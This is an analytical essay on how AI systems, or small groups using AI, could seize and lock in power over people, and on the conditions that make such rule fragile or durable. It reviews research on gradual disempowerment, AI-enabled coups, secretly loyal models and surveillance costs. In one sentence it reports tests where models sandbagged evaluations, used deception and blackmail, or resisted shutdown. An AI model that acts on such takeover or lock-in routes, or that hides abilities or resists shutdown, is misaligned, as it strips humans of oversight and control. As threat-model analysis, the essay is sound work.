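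Foucault reserved "power" for relations between people and used "capacity" for what we can do to things. In *Do Humans and Machines Dream of Resistance?*, Ayala (2026) argues that excluding the non-human from power relations is itself an exercise of power. He compares this exclusion to speciesism, the habit of favouring one's own species. Critics of speciesism accept that humans differ from other animals, but deny that the difference justifies ranking them below us.

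Ayala finds a kind of resistance in how language models choose words. A model scores each possible next word, divides the scores by a setting called the temperature, converts the results into probabilities and picks a word at random according to them. If two words score 2 and 1, the model picks the first 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, 88 per cent at 0.5 and 62 per cent at 2. So a user who wants one exact result will sometimes get a different one that still makes sense, and have to rewrite the request. Ayala counts this as resistance because it makes the controller adjust, whether or not the machine intends anything.

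By that standard, a knot in a plank resists the carpenter who has to move his saw. Ayala accepts that he is drawing a functional analogy. But resistance of this kind serves no aim, so it wouldn't help an AI system rule anyone. He is more cautious about other evidence that is more relevant here. In controlled tests, some models have hidden their abilities when they detected an evaluation, and some have used deception and blackmail or tried to avoid being switched off.

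Ayala mainly discusses people's power over AI and leaves AI's power over people to later work. Foucault's definition applies more easily to AI's power over people, because it requires the controlled to be free to act in several ways, and people are. An AI system that determines which jobs, loans and news reach people acts on their actions, whether or not the system itself is free.

### What would happen to the old ways out

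Human rulers have lost power, or had to share it, because they needed their subjects' labour, left decisions to subordinates, relied on guards who changed sides, faced subjects who together refused to obey, or died. An AI controller might escape most of these dangers if it didn't need people.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how much currently depends on human labour. For over a century, about 60 per cent of American national output has gone to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output. States need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which has given them reason to educate people and extend their rights. If AI did nearly all the work, people would lose their main source of income, and a state could live off taxes on AI profits, much as some states live off oil. People would then be close to Emerson's limiting case,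 in which the controlled have nothing to withhold.

Even a very capable controller can't foresee every case, so it would still have to leave some discretion to others. But it might leave that discretion to other AI systems rather than to people. If an AI system ran a hospital and left some decisions to a nurse, she could still trade her good judgement for favours, but she would lose that leverage if another AI system made those decisions instead.

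Automated guards would also differ from human ones in how they refuse orders. Suppose a ruler orders 1,000 human guards to shoot. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing, about 100 will refuse. If the guards are instead identical copies of one AI system in identical situations, they may all respond alike, with a 90 per cent chance that none refuses and a 10 per cent chance that all do. The ruler then faces fewer small mutinies but a greater risk of losing the whole force at once. If the guards also share the ruler's aims, he comes close to the case in the guardianship model where betrayal is impossible.

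Mass refusal would lose its force too. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that once loyal AI systems do all the essential work, the population can't significantly harm the ruler by inaction. People would have to resort to sabotage, such as cutting power lines. They would keep a little power as long as preventing sabotage was expensive.

Software doesn't age and its owner can store copies, so succession looks like the easiest problem for AI to solve. But old age may not be the main danger to human dictators. Finnveden and colleagues report an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged. An AI controller would also have its own succession problem. It would have to make sure that any more capable replacement it built shared its aims, and if it didn't build one, a rival might do so first.

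### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of society without any AI system trying to take it. They think economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without people. If AI replaced people in most of their roles, the systems would depend on people less and so would probably serve them less well. People would also find the systems harder to steer. Firms and states that kept people in charge would lose out to those that didn't. Loss of control in one area would spread to others, until people could no longer influence what happened to them.

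The argument depends heavily on two premises. The first is that AI will become better or cheaper than people at nearly everything, including making decisions. The second, which is less certain, is that people's deliberate control would weaken badly once nobody needed their work. Pensioners do little paid work, and governments still look after them because they vote. But pensioners live among workers and soldiers who care about them, and no whole population has ever been in their position. Oil states are the nearest example, and researchers dispute how much oil has weakened democracy there.

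A government could pay everyone an income from AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then depend on the state while the state no longer depended on their taxes. The payments would relieve poverty but increase the state's power over the people who receive them.

This kind of disempowerment might not involve a ruler whom people could depose. On Lazar's account, only agents have power, so an economy that had stopped serving people would be a social structure rather than a holder of power. People might still be unable to regain control.

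Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He says that feedback in *Gradual Disempowerment* only ever makes the problem worse. He expects people to start organising for and against AI before the most advanced systems arrive, because people act on what they expect. For example, depositors who think a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in social life caused by the expectation that a technological threshold is approaching.

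Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They say people might notice the danger and still fail to stop it, because companies could use their growing wealth to influence the governments people relied on for protection. Jedlička is right that such influence may not always work. But his objection casts more doubt on whether disempowerment would happen than on whether it would last, because people who revolt after machines have replaced them no longer have labour to withhold, as early strikers do. He also lists lock-in among the social mechanisms he expects, so a conflict over AI could end by entrenching AI's position.

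### Coups that need few people

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a faster route, in which a small group of people uses AI to seize a state. Past plotters needed soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or inform on them. Plotters whose AI systems could do those jobs would need far fewer people.

They describe three dangers. A head of government could deploy AI systems openly loyal to him. Someone at an AI company could train a system to have a secret loyalty, which might remain after an army bought the system. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at hacking, weapons design or strategy. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds improved surveillance and "successful alignment to bad values". Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. Better alignment would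 therefore make AI systems less likely to rule people themselves, but could make it easier for some people to use AI to rule others.

The argument assumes that AI can replace soldiers and officials, that it will be loyal to the plotter, and that nobody else has comparable AI with which to stop him. The last assumption is especially important, because if rival officers had equally good systems, the plotter would again need allies. Davidson and colleagues therefore want several parties to have access to the most powerful systems and to check them for hidden loyalties. The LessWrong post also recommends such audits, but says there has been little empirical work on the problem.

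Seizing power is easier than keeping it forever. A dictator with an automated army would have to worry about the software and anyone able to change it, rather than about his generals. He would also grow old, unless medicine prevented that. If the software overthrew him, AI would rule people itself instead of serving a human ruler.

### The case for lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to build an institution that pursued its aims for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. The institution's aims could be a dictator's, or they could include holding democratic elections, so it wouldn't necessarily dominate people.

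The first step is to preserve the aims. Computers can store exact copies in many places and compare them to find errors. If each of three copies has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong about something, the majority will be wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time. With five copies, this falls to about 0.001 per cent.

The institution also has to keep acting on those aims. An AI system has to learn about a changing world, and its aims might shift as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues suggest frequently resetting systems to a version that others have tested. For an important decision, the institution could start several copies of the original system, give each the facts in a different order and compare their answers. If certain ideas kept changing the systems' aims, the institution could ban those ideas or even halt technological progress.

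Finally, the institution has to stop anyone from overthrowing it. Finnveden and colleagues consider giving every person an AI guard, though they think much less surveillance would probably be enough. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power that they thought comparable to a human brain's. At that price, watching one person for a year would cost about $88,000, and watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion, roughly seven times world output in 2022. If the price fell a hundredfold, the cost would be about 7 per cent of that output. They cite estimates of past price falls ranging from sixfold to 300-fold per decade.

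They regard the first and third steps as solid and are less sure of the second. But the third step assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. The argument depends heavily on this assumption, since an institution with no serious rivals and an unlimited supply of loyal workers would be hard to overthrow. Such dominance also makes alignment easier, because the institution could use slow, expensive methods of checking its systems without falling behind anyone.

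Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build it. They add that it wouldn't need to be fully secure at first. It could make itself safe for a few decades, then use that time to make itself safe for a few centuries. If this made the yearly risk fall fast enough, it would meet the requirement for lock-in.

### Human workers and spare parts

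AGI as Finnveden and colleagues define it could run mines and chip factories as well as write programs. A less capable AI controller would still need people for some of this work, as AI systems do now. How much power that gave people would depend on whether they or the AI could hold out longer.

Suppose that only people can make new chips and 10 per cent of the controller's chips fail each year. If the workers go on strike, the controller will still have half its chips after about six and a half years. If it also controls the food supply, the workers may last only a few weeks. They could win if they had their own food, or if the controller could barely manage with the chips it had.

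The controller might also need only a few thousand specialists, whom it could reward or threaten, as rulers do with oil workers. The specialists would then have some power and everyone else very little. The controller would have good reason to automate the specialists' jobs first, so people's best chance to use its dependence on them might come early.

### Rivalry among AI systems

An AI system that had to compete with others couldn't rely on the dominance that Finnveden and colleagues assume. Conflicts among rulers have sometimes helped the people below them. During the American Civil War, about 180,000 black soldiers, many of them former slaves, fought for the Union, whose victory led to the end of slavery. The Union needed soldiers, but rival AI systems would have much less reason to seek people's help if machines could fight and work better. People might still gain if one rival's aims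 included their freedom.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose a system of checks and balances among people, states, businesses and AI. It could prevent any one of them from dominating as long as each had some way to restrain the others. If people lost their economic and military importance, their place in the system would depend on the others continuing to respect the rules.

The rivals could also reach a settlement that excludes people. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that groups with different aims might jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise, which would solve the problem of trusting one another's promises. Anyone left out would face a coalition. People might also be unable to follow the negotiations. Ayala mentions Gibberlink, a project in which two AI agents on a call switched from speech to sounds that people couldn't understand. The developers had set up the agents to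 switch, although Ayala calls it spontaneous, so the case shows that machines can communicate in ways people can't follow, but not that they will do so without being set up to.

If rival AI systems neither made peace nor defeated one another, no system's aims would be locked in, but people might still spend centuries under a succession of AI controllers.

### Shared errors and outside shocks

A majority vote among copies works well only if they make mistakes independently. Copies of the same system may share a flaw, and adding more copies won't help in a situation that misleads all of them. If the yearly risk of a fatal situation like this stayed constant, however small, the institution would eventually fall.

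Finnveden and colleagues propose that the institution search for such situations, give its copies different information and learn from each mistake. These methods could reduce the risk if the institution survived its early mistakes. Copies with different experiences might also disagree about what their aims require, and fight over it. A central authority could settle such disputes, but Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that it would also be a single point of failure.

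Natural disasters are a smaller problem. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that natural events have about a one in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. If that risk stayed the same, humanity would have about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding both for a million years. An AI civilisation might do better, because diseases wouldn't affect it and it could use nuclear power if dust blocked the sun. But it might be more vulnerable than people to other events, such as solar storms that damage electrical grids.

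Outside shocks to human regimes have often come from other states. A world government would face no threat from other states, as Caplan feared. Finnveden and colleagues make an exception for alien civilisations as a source of outside shocks, but think we probably won't encounter one for billions of years.

### Collapse without recovery

Even if every AI controller eventually fell, people might not regain control. Another AI could take over, or the machinery that supplied people with food and medicine could fail along with the controller. Jedlička summarises a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which harms from AI accumulate until society collapses irreversibly, leaving nobody with a stable system of control.

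*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. People are permanently disempowered if they lose meaningful influence over civilisation's future and every realistic way to regain it, even if they remain alive and prosperous. Delegating decisions to AI isn't enough to disempower people permanently, because they may still be able to replace the system or reverse its decisions.

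People can remain under AI control long after a particular AI controller falls. Suppose each AI controller has a 2 per cent chance of falling in any year. When one falls, people regain control one time in four, and otherwise another AI system with the same risk replaces it. The first controller has a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century. But people's chance of regaining control is 0.5 per cent a year, so there is a 61 per cent chance that they will still be under AI control after a century (0.995¹⁰⁰).

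That chance might also fall over time. People who had spent a century without running power stations, courts or farms would find it harder to take over when the system failed. A society that kept those skills, along with some land and equipment outside the system, would have a better chance.

### What livestock can show

Kulveit and colleagues briefly compare people in an AI-run economy to cattle on an industrial farm, living in a system they neither understand nor influence. Cattle do have some influence, though. They kick, break fences and occasionally kill farmers. They also refuse to walk towards shadows or dangling chains, which led the animal scientist Temple Grandin to redesign the passages that take them to slaughter. The new design made the journey less frightening for the cattle and helped the slaughterhouses run more smoothly.

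People have controlled cattle for about 10,000 years, and cattle have never reversed the relation. Farmers depend on their cows for milk, and a frightened cow may give less of it, so she has some influence over how the farmer treats her. But cows can't agree to withhold their milk until the farmer frees them. Rivalry among people hasn't freed them either, because raiders who steal a herd become its new owners.

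Farmers also control which cattle breed, and they have long preferred docile ones. Human rulers have rarely been able to maintain domination this way. An AI controller might reduce resistance more quickly than breeding would, by shaping what children learn and whom they trust.

The comparison between people and cattle fails in several ways. People can understand how they are being controlled, make plans with strangers and leave written instructions for their grandchildren. They are also building the systems that might one day control them, whereas cattle had no control over how humans evolved. But people can lose this advantage by failing to use it in time, and their ability to understand and plan would help less if an AI system could predict their plans as easily as a farmer predicts where his cows will walk.

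In another respect, the comparison may be too optimistic. Farmers keep cattle alive for meat and milk, but an AI controller might want nothing from people. Horses are a better guide to that danger. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in 1920, but only about 3 million by 1960, after tractors had replaced most of them. Their numbers fell because farmers had less use for them, not because the animals had rebelled or become harder to control.

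People have dominated livestock for thousands of years even though the animals resist, which is evidence that domination can last when the controller understands far more than the controlled. This doesn't show that AI will gain that much of an advantage over people.

### Conditions for fragility, durability and lock-in

In the table below, a fragile arrangement could fall within years or decades. A durable one could last for generations but would still be at risk of falling. One AI controller's rule would be locked in only if every condition were close to the last column, and a single condition in the first column might bring it down. People's subordination could be locked in more easily, because it could continue even if rival controllers kept replacing one another, so long as people had no means of taking over.

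| Condition | Fragile | Durable | Locked in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential work | Many people do it and can hold out longer than the controller | A few specialists do it, and the controller can reward or threaten them | Machines do all of it, including building and repairing machines |
| Enforcement | Human guards can refuse or change sides | Machines enforce orders, but outsiders can sometimes alter them | Machines enforce orders, and no outsider can alter them |
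| Rival AI systems | Rivals need people's help or want to free them | Rivals compete without needing people | No rivals remain, or they have a lasting agreement |
| Errors and changing aims | One shared error could disable every copy | Serious errors occur, but the controller usually recovers | The yearly risk of a fatal error shrinks fast enough for its total to stay small |
| New versions | Replacements often have different aims | Replacements usually keep the same aims | Every replacement keeps them, or the controller never needs one |
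| Outside shocks | One disaster could destroy the chips or power supply | Only a worldwide disaster could do so | The controller can rebuild after almost any disaster |
| People's ability to take over | Many people have the skills, supplies and freedom to organise | Some isolated groups still have them | Nobody has them or can realistically regain them |
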